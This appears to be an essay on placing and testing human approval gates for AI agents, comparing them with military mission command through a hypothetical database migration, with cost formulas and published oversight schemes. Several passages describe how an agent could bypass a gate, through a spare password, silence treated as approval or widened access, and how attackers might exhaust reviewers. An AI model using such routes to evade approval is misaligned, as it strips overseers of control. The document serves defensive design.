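# Where human approval constrains AI agents: choosing, placing and testing approval gates

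## Approval gates and mission command

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions. Each action is one step taken with a software tool, such as running a command, changing a file or sending a message. An approval gate is a point where the agent must stop until a person, the reviewer, approves or refuses what comes next. Companies set up these gates because agents now work alone for long stretches and some of their actions are hard to undo.

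An approval gate can look the same on screen whether or not it controls anything. A reviewer may click "approve" two hundred times without changing an outcome, or may refuse a deletion that the agent has already carried out. Anyone who sets up or inherits gates therefore has to find out which ones affect what happens. Armies have argued for more than 150 years over a version of this problem, deciding which decisions must go up to the commander and which the officer on the spot can take alone. One answer is mission command, in which superiors state the purpose and the limits, and subordinates choose the means. It fits AI agents imperfectly, but soldiers' reasons for delegating, and for refusing to delegate, are a good place to start.

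### A migration in 200 actions

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The job takes 200 actions and, without interruptions, 100 minutes, or an average of one action every 30 seconds. The team can undo 196 of the actions, such as copying a table, renaming a field or comparing two row counts. If one of these goes wrong, someone discards the copy and starts again.

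The remaining four are actions that the team cannot undo, or that reach beyond the team:

- The agent widens its own access. The team can withdraw the new permissions later, but in the meantime the agent can touch systems that belong to other people.
- It switches the live service to the new database. From that moment every customer feels any fault in the copy.
- It deletes the old records.
- It emails the customers about the change.

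To keep a person involved, the company could make the agent ask before every action. The reviewer would then have to answer 200 requests, and work would stop whenever the reviewer was away. Alternatively, the agent could run freely while someone watches the log, ready to stop it. If the watcher is away, the agent carries on unsupervised. Even when present, the watcher has to notice a bad action, understand it and interrupt it before it finishes, and a deletion can finish in a second or two. The company could also leave the agent alone and inspect the finished work. This may well be the best choice for the 196 reversible actions, since a mistake only means some rework. But if a bad email has already gone to every customer, the company can only apologize.

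A useful way to compare such arrangements is by what happens when the person does nothing. An action that needs approval doesn't happen, while one that the person only watches, or reviews once the work is finished, goes ahead.

### From Jena to the drill regulations of 1888

Histories of mission command usually start with Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena in 1806. The U.S. Army's current doctrine manual, *Mission Command* (2019), traces the idea to the reforms that followed and to three reformers, Gerhard von Scharnhorst, August von Gneisenau and, later, Helmuth von Moltke. (The manual misdates the battle to 1809.) Vandergriff's *How the Germans Defined Auftragstaktik* (2018) gives much the same account. *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics", is the German term for mission command.

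Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, relying on the German historian Stephan Leistenschneider, dates the beginning of mission command to 1858, when Prince William became regent of Prussia and began reforming the army. A cabinet order that December instructed generals to combat superiors' habit of intervening too early, because it kept subordinates from learning independence. On this account, Scharnhorst's reforms gave later thinkers little more than a starting point. This is probably the better account, as it rests on the first properly scholarly study of the question.

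*Auftragstaktik* (Nelsen, 1987) describes how, in the wars of 1866 against Austria and 1870–71 against France, deadlier weapons drove units so far apart that senior commanders could no longer see or direct them in detail. Captains and lieutenants had to take decisions that higher ranks had previously kept. Nobody had trained them for this, and the results were often disastrous, so the army began to train them. Its infantry drill regulations of 1888 told commanders to give general directions about what to do and let subordinates decide how. Delegation had come before the competence it needed, and people who hand work to AI agents may recognise that sequence.

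Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, supplied much of the reasoning behind mission command. He held that no plan reaches with any certainty past the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so detailed orders written in advance become outdated. In an 1869 instruction quoted by Vandergriff, he wrote, "The higher the authority, the shorter and more general will the orders be." He also thought that a commander who keeps stepping in gains very little, takes over other people's work and ends up with more tasks than he can do. A reviewer on the 140th of 200 approval requests is in a similar position.

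Not everyone in the German army agreed. The so-called normal-tacticians, among them the generals Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski, argued that infantry attacks had become so complicated that only uniform drill could hold them together. Stahel finds the worry reasonable, and the dispute continued into the early twentieth century. Even after the doctrine prevailed, practice remained uneven. Marco Sigg, whose research Stahel summarises, studied three German divisions of the Second World War and found little independent action at the lower levels. One training document of 1944 put deviation from orders at 5 per cent. Higher up, generals went far beyond their orders, sometimes on the pretext that they had been told "to destroy the enemy". The German army is therefore not a model to copy, and its record is weak evidence that delegation wins wars. It does show that a commander can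 use a broad statement of purpose to justify almost anything.

### The present American doctrine

English-speaking armies adopted the idea late. *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles* (Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern, 2026) reports that the term "mission command" entered U.S. Army doctrine only in 2003, though the Army's 1993 operations manual already required soldiers to know the intent of the commanders two levels above them. In its current manual, Army Doctrine Publication 6-0 (2019), the Army defines mission command as its approach to command and control, which lets subordinates make and carry out decisions locally as far as the situation allows.

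The 2012 edition of the Army's manual used "mission command" for a philosophy, a staff function and the computer systems that supported both. According to *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019), the Army rewrote the manual to end that confusion and brought back "command and control" as the wider term. Mission command is thus a way of exercising control. Commanders who use it still supervise, keep certain decisions for themselves (reserved decisions), and remain responsible for what their subordinates do with delegated authority.

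The 2019 edition appears to be still in force. Berntsen and colleagues treated it as current in October 2026, and the U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), an unofficial draft from March, lists the same edition. The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026) records that the Army adopted a new operating concept, multidomain operations, in 2022. The 2019 manual refers throughout to an older concept, but its definition and principles of mission command do not depend on that change.

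There are seven principles:

- Competence: commanders and subordinates have the training and experience to do their tasks to standard.
- Mutual trust: each side relies on the other to do its part, a confidence that takes time and shared experience to build.
- Shared understanding: everyone works from a common view of the situation and of the purpose.
- Commander's intent: the commander states briefly what the operation is for and what end state it should reach.
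- Mission orders: orders name the result and leave the method to the subordinate.
- Disciplined initiative: subordinates act on their own when their orders no longer fit, and stay within the intent when they do.
- Risk acceptance: commanders weigh risks and accept some of them, since waiting for certainty carries risks of its own.

Military practice has close parallels to all three ways of supervising the migration. In April 1864, Ulysses Grant left William Sherman free to fight Johnston's Confederate army in his own way, but asked to see his plan as early as possible. Today's U.S. Army expects subordinates, wherever they can, to report what they are about to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it, which corresponds to watching and interrupting. In the old German army, according to Nelsen, a subordinate who wanted to abandon an assigned task needed prior approval if he could get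 it. If he could not reach his commander, he acted on his own responsibility and justified himself afterwards. An approval gate for an AI agent has to do the opposite and block the action when nobody can be reached to approve it.

Air University's *Mission Command* notes that commanders who follow live data feeds feel compelled to step in when a subordinate departs slightly from what they expected, which erodes trust and the subordinate's habit of making decisions. Berntsen and colleagues found something similar when they scored how far new technology helped or hindered mission command in American doctrine and operations from 1989 to 1993. Equipment used by small units mostly helped, but networks that connected levels of command were associated with weaker trust between them. The scores are the researchers' own judgements on a few selected events, so the pattern is suggestive at best. An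 AI agent presumably does not lose confidence when a person interrupts it, so this harm from close supervision may not carry over.

### Why armies delegate, and how far the reasons carry over

Two reasons for delegating recur throughout this history. The first is that orders arrive late. The American field regulations of 1905, which the U.S. Army still quotes, advised against detailed instructions whenever an order would take a long time to arrive, because the situation might change in the meantime. The second is that the subordinate sees more. Adolf von Schell, a German exchange officer who taught Americans at Fort Benning in the 1930s, said that only the commander on the ground can judge the conditions there correctly. The 2019 manual adds that no single person can keep up with all the decisions a battle demands.

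An AI agent's request reaches the reviewer's phone in under a second. Radio brought a similar change between the world wars, and some German officers asked whether it had removed the need for independent juniors. Sigg's divisions suggest that it partly had, because better communications let senior officers lead their subordinates very closely. But radios and phones only speed up delivery. In the migration, the delay comes from the reviewer, who is in a meeting, asleep or still reading the previous request. The argument from quantity therefore applies better to AI agents than the argument from slow orders.

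The agent has just read the table structures and the error messages, while the reviewer has a one-line summary. But the agent may have no information about anything outside its tools, such as a sale that starts tonight or a lawyer's request to keep the old records until spring. The agent is usually better informed than the reviewer about the 196 reversible actions, but the reviewer is quite possibly better informed about the other four.

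Waiting also has different consequences for a battalion and an agent. A battalion that waits for permission loses the initiative to the enemy, so the U.S. Army tells subordinates to act when they are unsure whether to ask first or seize a fleeting chance, provided they can stay within the commander's intent. Pausing a migration mostly loses time, so an agent that is unsure whether it may delete the only remaining copy of the customer records should stop and ask. The military rule is wrong here because the circumstances that justify it, an enemy and a closing opportunity, are missing.

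### What it takes for a gate to constrain

A gate constrains an agent when a refusal there keeps the action from taking effect, and when the reviewer is in a position to refuse the right requests. Four conditions have to hold together:

1. The gate comes before the effect.
2. The action cannot go ahead without it.
3. The reviewer can tell a good request from a bad one.
4. The reviewer has the time and the authority to refuse.

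A gate should come before the effect, which may happen some time after the action. The agent might place the customer email in a queue that sends automatically at six o'clock, then ask for approval at five past, when the email has already gone out. A single gate at the end of the migration, where the reviewer signs off the whole job, also comes too late, because the deletion and the switch have already happened.

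An agent may also be able to bypass a well-placed gate. For example, it might need approval to use the deletion tool but also hold a database password that lets it delete the same records with a command. Or the software might treat ten minutes of silence as approval. In either case, the agent can act without the reviewer's approval. This is why wider access counts as one of the four actions that matter, even though the team can withdraw it, because new permissions may let the agent bypass the other three gates.

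An approval gate also depends on whether the reviewer has the information, authority and time to reject a bad request. Suppose an agent asks to switch the live service to a new database that lacks 2,000 of the old records. If the request gives no further detail, even a conscientious reviewer can't distinguish it from one made when the copy is perfect. Row counts for both databases would show the gap, but the reviewer still couldn't stop the switch if a manager had promised it by midnight and would overrule any objection. Even without that manager, a reviewer with only thirty seconds to read a page of technical detail couldn't reliably catch the problem.

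These conditions suggest two measurements. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that a reviewer or an automatic check refuses. It depends on whether the reviewer can recognise harm and is free to refuse. The stop rate is the share of refusals that prevent the refused effect, and it depends on where the gate is placed and whether the agent can get round it. If the stop rate is measured only on refusals of harmful requests, multiplying the two rates gives the share of harmful requests that the gate stops. For example, if a reviewer refuses 40 of 50 harmful requests, the catch rate is 80 per cent. If 36 of those 40 refusals hold, the stop rate is 90 per cent, and the gate has stopped 36 of the 50 requests, or 72 per cent. Of the 14 harmful actions that took effect, the reviewer approved ten and refused four. Neither rate counts actions that never reach the gate, so a team could score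 100 per cent on both and still lose the old records because an agent used a spare password to bypass the gate.

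## Choosing which decisions a person keeps

The four actions that deserve a gate in the migration were easy to pick out. The choice is less obvious on most jobs, but teams can learn from officers, who have written down which decisions they delegate and which they keep.

### What commanders reserve, and how

The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023) mostly argues for delegation but lists a few exceptions. Nuclear operations, and certain cyber and space operations, need consistency more than initiative. Commanders may also keep other decisions to reduce strategic risk or preserve resources, or because subordinates lack the ability, knowledge, information or awareness to decide. Many operational decisions also stay with the most senior commanders unless an order specifically delegates them.

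American commanders have four main ways to keep a decision for themselves. A decision point is a place or moment in the plan where the commander expects to make a key choice, such as whether to commit the reserve once the enemy crosses a river. Critical information requirements are the few facts the commander needs to make such choices in time. Control measures are lines, areas and rules that limit what units may do. For example, artillery generally may not fire into a no-fire area without permission from the headquarters that set it up. A commander can also withhold approval authority, so that only a specified level of command may approve an action.

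An approval gate for an agent needs something like all four of these devices. In the migration, the decision point is the moment before the switch to the new database, and the critical information is the row counts. A permission that keeps the agent out of the billing system is a control measure. A rule that only the head of operations may approve the deletion withholds authority. If a company builds the approval button but leaves out the row counts, the approver has the authority to decide but lacks the information that makes the approval useful.

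These devices can leave a subordinate a lot of room to decide. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American air headquarters gave a wing based in Turkey three broad tasks, one of which was to attack Iraq's northern air bases. Brigadier General Lee Downer decided how to carry them out, and his wing flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day. The headquarters kept authority over his operational plans and occasionally ordered a specific mission.

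Withholding authority can also go badly. On 12 March 1994, Bosnian Serb artillery opened fire on French peacekeepers near Bihac. Two NATO attack aircraft arrived within minutes of the request for help, but the UN Secretary-General's special representative had to authorise any strike, and he spent several hours seeking a political solution. He approved a strike at midnight on the 13th. Bad weather, poor communications and trouble finding the targets again then caused more delay, and the commanders called the mission off. Many French soldiers were injured in the meantime. The US Air Force presents this as undue retention of authority, which is only half convincing. A political official had good reason to keep the decision, because an air strike during a negotiation has effects far beyond the unit under fire, but he couldn't make it in the time available.

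Operation Linebacker II, the bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972, is a clearer case of keeping the wrong decisions. Strategic Air Command planned most of the B-52 missions from Omaha, Nebraska. Its planners sent formations towards Hanoi from the same direction and at the same altitude on successive attacks, barred crews from defensive manoeuvres on bomb runs, and fixed the bank angle of the turn after the bombs fell. The North Vietnamese shot down or damaged 24 B-52s. The crews knew that the rules were contributing to the losses, but headquarters would not listen. The same rigidity suited the command's usual job of controlling nuclear weapons.

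### Four criteria

The Air Force's reasons and cases suggest four questions to ask about any decision. The Air Force does not set them out as a single test, so they are partly an interpretation.

- Is the effect impossible to undo? The Air Force gives consistency as its reason for controlling nuclear operations tightly, but it surely matters too that nobody can take back a nuclear strike.
- Does the effect reach beyond the unit? A subordinate may accept a risk without being able to see its wider consequences from his own level.
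- Does the decision accept a risk above the delegate's authority? Subordinates may not accept more risk than their superior allows, though the superior can sometimes accept it on their behalf.
- Does it depart from the intent? Subordinates choose the means, not the purpose.

If the answer is yes, the decision is a candidate for keeping, but it may still be better to delegate it if it is urgent or the delegate is better informed. Strategic Air Command's planners, for example, knew less about the defences of Hanoi than the crews who had just flown through them.

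### Authority, responsibility and the comparison with officers

In Air Force doctrine, a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. Authority is permission to decide, which a commander can share with a captain. Responsibility is the duty to answer to a superior for the result, and the superior never agreed to accept the captain's answer instead. If responsibility moved with authority, a commander could avoid blame for any disaster by handing the decision to someone unprepared for it. The commander chooses the delegate, sets the limits and decides how much to supervise, and answers for those choices whatever the captain does.

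This applies even more strongly to an AI agent, which can't answer for its own part as a captain can. The company that runs the migration stays responsible for it, whether or not an employee clicked "approve". But the Air Force warns that commanders who have to answer for things reasonably beyond their control protect themselves by taking back the authority they delegated. Similarly, a company that blames its reviewers for every agent mistake, including ones that no approval request could have revealed, will probably end up requiring approval for everything.

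Officers differ from agents in other ways that matter for delegation. An officer shares years of training and experience with the commander. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lieutenant Colonel Brad Webb's helicopter crews worked for seven days from a three-word statement of intent, "go help Americans". The instruction was enough because Webb knew what his superiors would count as help and how to provide it. An agent may have learned a great deal about organisations in general, but it has not spent ten years in the one it works for. An officer also has a career to lose, and so has a reason to hesitate before doing something irreversible. Officers can also object, as the B-52 crews did, although an objection achieves little if it is ignored.

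A team, however, can run an agent through the same task a thousand times on a dummy database, which an army cannot do with a captain. It can also remove a permission outright, whereas a commander can usually only forbid an action. Agents also do something like objecting. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite measurements by the AI company Anthropic in which agents checked in with their users more often as tasks grew more complex.

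The criteria seem to carry over from human delegates to AI agents better than the trust does. Whether anyone can restore a deleted record, for example, doesn't depend on who deleted it. The team still has to consider the delegate when deciding how much to leave to it. An officer can work from a three-word order because of shared background, and with an agent the team should rely on tests and hard limits instead.

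### Deciding once for a whole class

A person can keep a decision without making it again at every use. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), for example, senior officials must review any autonomous weapon system before its development and deployment, unless it meets specific exemptions (Army Recognition, *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*). After that, commanders and operators decide whether to use the weapon. They must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

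In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that the department's policy on autonomous weapons required a person to authorise each engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, rejects that reading of the 2012 version as plainly wrong. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise human judgement over the use of force. The Cove, an Australian Army website, sets this requirement beside Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies how many approvals a weapon needs.

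For a system that acts faster than anyone can read a request, one careful decision informed by test results may well be worth more than many hurried ones. It is hard to tell whether the Pentagon's review has worked that way, and an outsider can't say whether it has ever stopped anything. Before the 2023 revision, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The Deputy Secretary can also waive most of the review for urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense. In June 2026 the department was still largely unwilling to discuss how it had applied the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

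The January 2023 version of the directive is probably still in force, but it may soon change. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed that version as the latest update. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders a new update within 90 days and a review every year because AI capabilities change so quickly. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without any public announcement of a new text.

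One problem with approving a class of agent actions once, instead of approving each action, is deciding where the class ends. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone that carries the explosive. Similarly, a company that approves "database tools" as a class should know whether the class includes a general command line, which can do everything the database tools do.

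The other problem is that the system changes after approval. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. An agent that keeps memories from earlier runs changes from one week to the next, even without an announced update. It may also choose new tools or sources while it works. The paper concludes that the decision to field such a system becomes "a continuing act", and that where evidence is missing, somebody should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty under set expiry conditions. An approval for a class of actions should likewise name the model, tools and systems it covers, and lapse when any of them changes.

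### A procedure for agents

For a company about to set up gates, the criteria turn into six steps:

1. List every kind of action that the agent's tools and permissions allow, including those nobody expects it to take.
2. Ask the four questions about each kind.
3. Where every answer is no, let the agent act and inspect the work afterwards.
4. Where an answer is yes, try to change it. A backup may make a deletion reversible, and a narrower permission may keep an effect inside the team.
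5. If the answer is still yes, forbid the action if the job doesn't need it. Otherwise consider a gate, and name a reviewer with the authority to accept that risk.
6. Write down what would make the list out of date, such as a new model or a new tool.

In the migration, the deletion fails the first question, wider access fails the second, and the customer email fails both. The switch to the new database is less clear-cut. If it causes a fault, the team might be able to switch back within minutes, but every customer would already have felt it, so the switch needs a gate because of its reach.

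The fourth question is the hard one, because nobody can list every departure from the intent in advance. Suppose the new database rejects 300 old phone numbers and the agent decides to leave them out of the copy. The team could easily put them back, and nobody outside the team would notice. But the company asked the agent to move its records, not to remove any. Either the agent has to recognise the departure and ask, or an automatic comparison of the two databases has to detect the omission.

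### How published schemes sort actions

A simple scheme has three tiers: auto-approve, notify and block. The agent takes low-risk actions without asking, tells a person about medium-risk ones, and stops before high-risk ones. The notify tier suits actions that the team can reverse after hearing about them, such as renaming a shared folder, because it is not an approval gate. "Block" can mean that the agent waits for approval or that it may never act, and a written policy should specify which.

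*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a scheme in which software first checks rules that forbid an action unconditionally, then rules that allow one automatically, and sends any remaining action to a person. A person therefore reviews any action that nobody anticipated, which is a sensible default. The scheme sorts actions by whether anyone can reverse them and how much damage a mistake would do. Categories that are too coarse cause the rules to block safe actions, while overly fine ones make the rules hard to maintain.

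Bengio and colleagues describe several commercial versions. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation or return control so that a person can change the details first. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. The option to edit is useful because a reviewer who finds one wrong date in the customer email can correct it, and has less reason to approve the email with the error just to avoid making the agent start over.

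The companion report's Principle 10, on human oversight, assumes that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It calls for human decisions at defined points, which the company chooses based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The principle includes four forms of oversight: approval before the action, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. Bengio and colleagues also cite a framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which lists four triggers for human approval. Most of the criteria from doctrine have a counterpart in these lists, though some match only loosely.

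| Criterion from doctrine | Singapore's approval triggers | Huang and Zhou's dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the effect | Irreversible actions | Reversibility |
| The effect reaches beyond the team | High-stakes decisions, in part | Impact, in part |
| The risk is above the agent's authority | User-defined boundaries, if users set them by size of loss | None |
| The action departs from the intent | Outlier behaviour, in part | None |

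Outlier behaviour is only a partial match because an agent can act outside the intent while doing ordinary things, as with the phone numbers. The third row matters more in practice. Singapore's triggers and Huang and Zhou's dimensions help a company decide when to ask a person, but not which person. An army would decide that first, because a lieutenant can't approve a risk that only a general may accept. If a request to delete all customer records goes only to a junior engineer, the company has an approval gate but hasn't reserved the decision for someone with the authority to make it.

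Principle 10 also recommends graduated autonomy, in which a company relaxes its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This resembles the Air Force's view that commanders and subordinates build trust over time. Relaxing the requirements is reasonable as long as the agent's record is for the same kind of action, because copying five hundred tables correctly is almost no evidence that an agent will handle deletions correctly.

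### What a gate is worth

The four questions produce a list of candidates, and some candidates aren't worth a reviewer's time. A rough value for a gate, each time the agent reaches it, is

value = p × L × d × s − c

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the loss that a refusal would still prevent, d is the catch rate, s is the stop rate and c is the cost of the review. The figures below are assumptions, including the catch and stop rates, which a real team would have to measure. They price the reviewer's time at $120 an hour.

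| | Delete the old records | Make a minor edit |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| L | $100,000 | $20 |
| d | 0.5 | 1 (best case) |
| s | 1 | 1 (best case) |
| Avoided loss, p × L × d × s | $1,000 | $0.10 |
| c | $10 (five minutes) | $0.67 (twenty seconds) |
| Value | $990 | −$0.57 |

The deletion gate saves more than it costs even if the reviewer misses half of the bad requests. Reviewing the minor edit loses money even if the reviewer catches every error. If all 196 reversible actions in the migration were like that edit, reviewing them would take 65 minutes and cost about $131, but would avoid at most $19.60 of expected loss.

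These inputs are uncertain, so it helps to check how wrong they could be. With the other figures unchanged, the deletion gate breaks even when p is 0.0002, or one harmful deletion in 5,000, so the estimate of p could be a hundred times too high and the gate would still pay for itself. A team would need a track record of roughly 15,000 clean deletions to show that p is below 0.0002, because if n similar, independent deletions all go well, it can be about 95 per cent confident that p is below 3/n. The edit is a closer call, since its gate would break even at a loss of $133 with a perfect reviewer.

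L needs the most care, because a backup can lower it sharply. Without a gate or a backup, the expected loss from the deletion is $2,000. A gate cuts that to $1,000, plus $10 for the review. A backup that lets the team restore everything for $3,000 cuts it to $60, plus the cost of the backup. The backup is therefore the better choice if it costs less than $950, and adding a gate to it would save only about $20 more, after paying for the review. A backup isn't always possible, though. If a privacy law requires the company to delete the records, keeping a copy defeats the purpose.

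### Where the formula fails

The formula leaves out wrong refusals. If the reviewer turns down 5 per cent of the good deletions and each mistake costs $200 in rework, that adds an average of $9.80 to each review and almost doubles its cost. The formula also leaves out the agent's waiting time, unless the team includes that in c.

It also relies on averages, which suits a large firm that can absorb an occasional $100,000 loss. A small company that would go bankrupt from such a loss should put a gate on the deletion at much lower values of p. If customers bear most of the damage, a company that counts only its own losses will set L too low, which is one reason to keep "does it reach beyond the team?" as a separate question.

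The terms also affect one another. Bengio and colleagues report that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as requests repeat, as a core weakness of approval prompts. If gates on the minor edits tire the reviewer so much that the catch rate for the deletion drops from 0.5 to 0.3, they add $400 in expected loss that the figures for the edits leave out. Researchers at Google DeepMind, whom Bengio and colleagues also cite, expect attackers to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. Such an attack raises p and lowers d, so a catch rate from ordinary work would be too optimistic.

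The most serious failure is that the formula is applied to one action at a time. Suppose an outside contractor has had access to a test area for months, which was fine because it held only made-up data. The agent now copies real customer records there to track down a bug. The copy is easy to delete and never leaves the company's systems, so it passes all four questions, and L looks close to zero. But the contractor can now read every customer's details, and will still know anything they have read after the copy is deleted.

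Repetition can have the same effect. Suppose the agent uses one script to make the minor edit to 5,000 records, and the script has a 0.005 chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the loss is 5,000 times $20, or $100,000. Reviewing each edit separately would still lose money, but a single $10 review of the script before it runs, with a catch rate of 0.5 and a stop rate of 1, avoids $250 of expected loss. The team should therefore apply the formula to the largest group of actions that could go wrong together.

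That works for a group somebody has thought of, such as the edits made by one script. For combinations nobody foresaw, like the contractor and the test area, Huang and Zhou propose "blast radius control", which sets layered limits on the files an agent can reach, its network connections, how often it can call other services and how much it can spend. A rule that the test area can't connect to the customer database would have prevented the leak even if nobody had remembered the contractor.

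## Stating intent and limits for the work between gates

Four of the migration's 200 actions stop at a gate. For the other 196, the agent has only its instructions and whatever limits the company has built into its tools. An army faces the same problem when a unit loses touch with its commander, so commanders explain a mission's purpose well enough for the unit to work out what to do next.

### Purpose, key tasks and end state

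In U.S. Army doctrine, a commander's intent can have three parts. The purpose is the wider reason for the operation, beyond the unit's own task. Key tasks are what the force as a whole must achieve along the way, such as controlling a piece of ground, and the commander gives a reason for each. The end state is the conditions that should exist when the operation ends.

The Army wants soldiers to remember the intent even without the written order, so an intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. Commanders write the intent themselves. Field Marshal William Slim, who led British forces in Burma in the Second World War, always drafted the intention himself and left the rest of his orders to other people.

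The intent also limits how far a subordinate may take disciplined initiative. Before departing from orders, a subordinate should consider whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation.

On the night of 9–10 July 1943, high winds scattered American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. They were meant to form a buffer ahead of the coastal landings. Without waiting to regroup, small groups cut communication lines, blocked roads and attacked whatever nearby looked German or Italian. The most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure. "Attack whatever looks like the enemy" was a good enough rule that night because almost any disruption served the purpose. An agent that deletes whatever looks old follows a similar rule, but some of what looks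 old in a company's systems is still in use.

### Two instructions for the migration

Suppose the company gives its agent this instruction:

> Move the customer records to the new database, clean up the old one and let people know when it's done.

A colleague who had sat through the planning meetings would probably do the right thing. The agent has only the sentence. "Clean up" could mean removing temporary files or removing everything, and "people" could mean the team or every customer. A better instruction starts with the intent:

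> Support staff can't look up a customer's history during a call because the old database is too slow. We're moving the records to a new database so that they can. Copy every record, because staff will assume a missing order never existed. Keep the live service running, because customers order at all hours. At the end, the new database holds every record unchanged, the live service runs on it, and the old records have been deleted.

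It then adds standing limits, the rules that a person sets in advance about what the agent may do without asking:

> Work only in the two customer databases, with the access you have now. If the new database rejects records, put them in a separate table there and tell us how many. Stop and ask before you widen your access, switch the live service, change or delete anything in the old database, or email customers. Only the head of operations can approve the deletion. If nobody answers, carry on with other parts of the job, but don't do what you asked about.

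| Possible action | First instruction | Second instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a table | Permits it | Permits it |
| Add an index to the new database to speed up lookups | Unclear | Permits it, because it serves the purpose |
| Leave out 300 phone numbers that the new database rejects | Unclear | Forbids it; the agent sets them aside and reports them |
| Use an administrator's password from a settings file | Unclear | Requires approval |
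| Switch the live service | Arguably permits it | Requires approval |
| Delete the old records | Arguably permits it | Requires approval from the head of operations |
| Email every customer | Arguably permits it | Requires approval |

The second instruction gives the agent more freedom in one respect. An agent that knows why the company is moving the records can see that slow lookups would defeat the purpose, and can add an index without asking, even though nobody requested one. The limits will still miss some cases. For example, no rule covers copying large tables at noon, which might slow the live service without stopping it. The agent would have to infer that it should copy more slowly or wait, based on the stated reason that customers order at all hours.

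### Checking the agent's understanding

People misread good instructions too, so armies use backbriefs to check that subordinates have understood an order. Right after receiving it, subordinates tell the commander what the commander wants and why. Once they have a plan, they explain it to the commander before acting.

Sherman's reply to Grant in April 1864 did both. He sent his plan six days after the date on Grant's letter and promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Banks, another Union general. Grant had written that he wanted all parts of the army to work together, and the promise showed that Sherman understood what this required of him.

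An agent can paraphrase almost any instruction fluently, so having it repeat the purpose is a weak test of understanding. A better test is to ask for details that could be wrong, such as which tables it will touch and in what order, what it is assuming, and what it will leave alone. If the agent answers that it will pause the old database's nightly backups to speed up the copying, the team has found a misunderstanding before it does any harm.

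Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode that works much like a backbrief. According to Anthropic's settings guide, *Permission modes*, the agent explores the files and writes a plan, and in most sessions it can't edit anything until the user approves. The user can also change the plan or send it back. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject plans far more often than single actions. But a backbrief covers only what the agent expects to do. When the new database rejects 300 phone numbers halfway through, the agent has to rely on the intent and the limits.

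### Delegating to machines

Two papers from 2026 take ideas about delegation between people and apply them to machines. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for people and agents that hand work to one another. The paper reports no experiments, but several parts of the framework help with writing instructions.

One rule is that nobody should delegate a task unless someone can check the result precisely. If a task is too vague or too costly to check, the delegator splits it up until each piece has a test. "Move the records correctly" doesn't meet this requirement, but "every table has the same rows and contents in both databases" does. In military terms, this is advice about how to write the end state.

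Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the "zone of indifference" from organisation theory, meaning the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They argue that for current agents this zone includes any request that doesn't trigger a safety filter. When work is delegated along a chain of agents, a small misreading can be passed all the way down the chain. They want agents to recognise when a harmless-looking request is ambiguous, and to query it or ask for a person.

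They suggest standing permissions for routine, reversible work, and temporary ones for high-stakes work that expire with the task and may need a person's approval. An agent that delegates part of a job should pass on only the access that part needs, so a helper that compares row counts in the migration could read the tables but not change them. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in a delegation chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or halt and get fresh authority from a person. An agent can't pay damages, so its acceptance of liability means little unless a company or an insurer stands behind it.

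In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that commanders should direct military robots through intent, as they direct people, instead of supervising each move. In their fictional example, a soldier is badly wounded, aircraft can't reach the area, and the commander sends the casualty to a field hospital in a self-driving vehicle. The commander chooses one of three routes, puts concealment before speed and sets two limits. The vehicle must report at once if its risk of detection rises above normal, and must notify the commander with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. The vehicle gives a backbrief and sets off.

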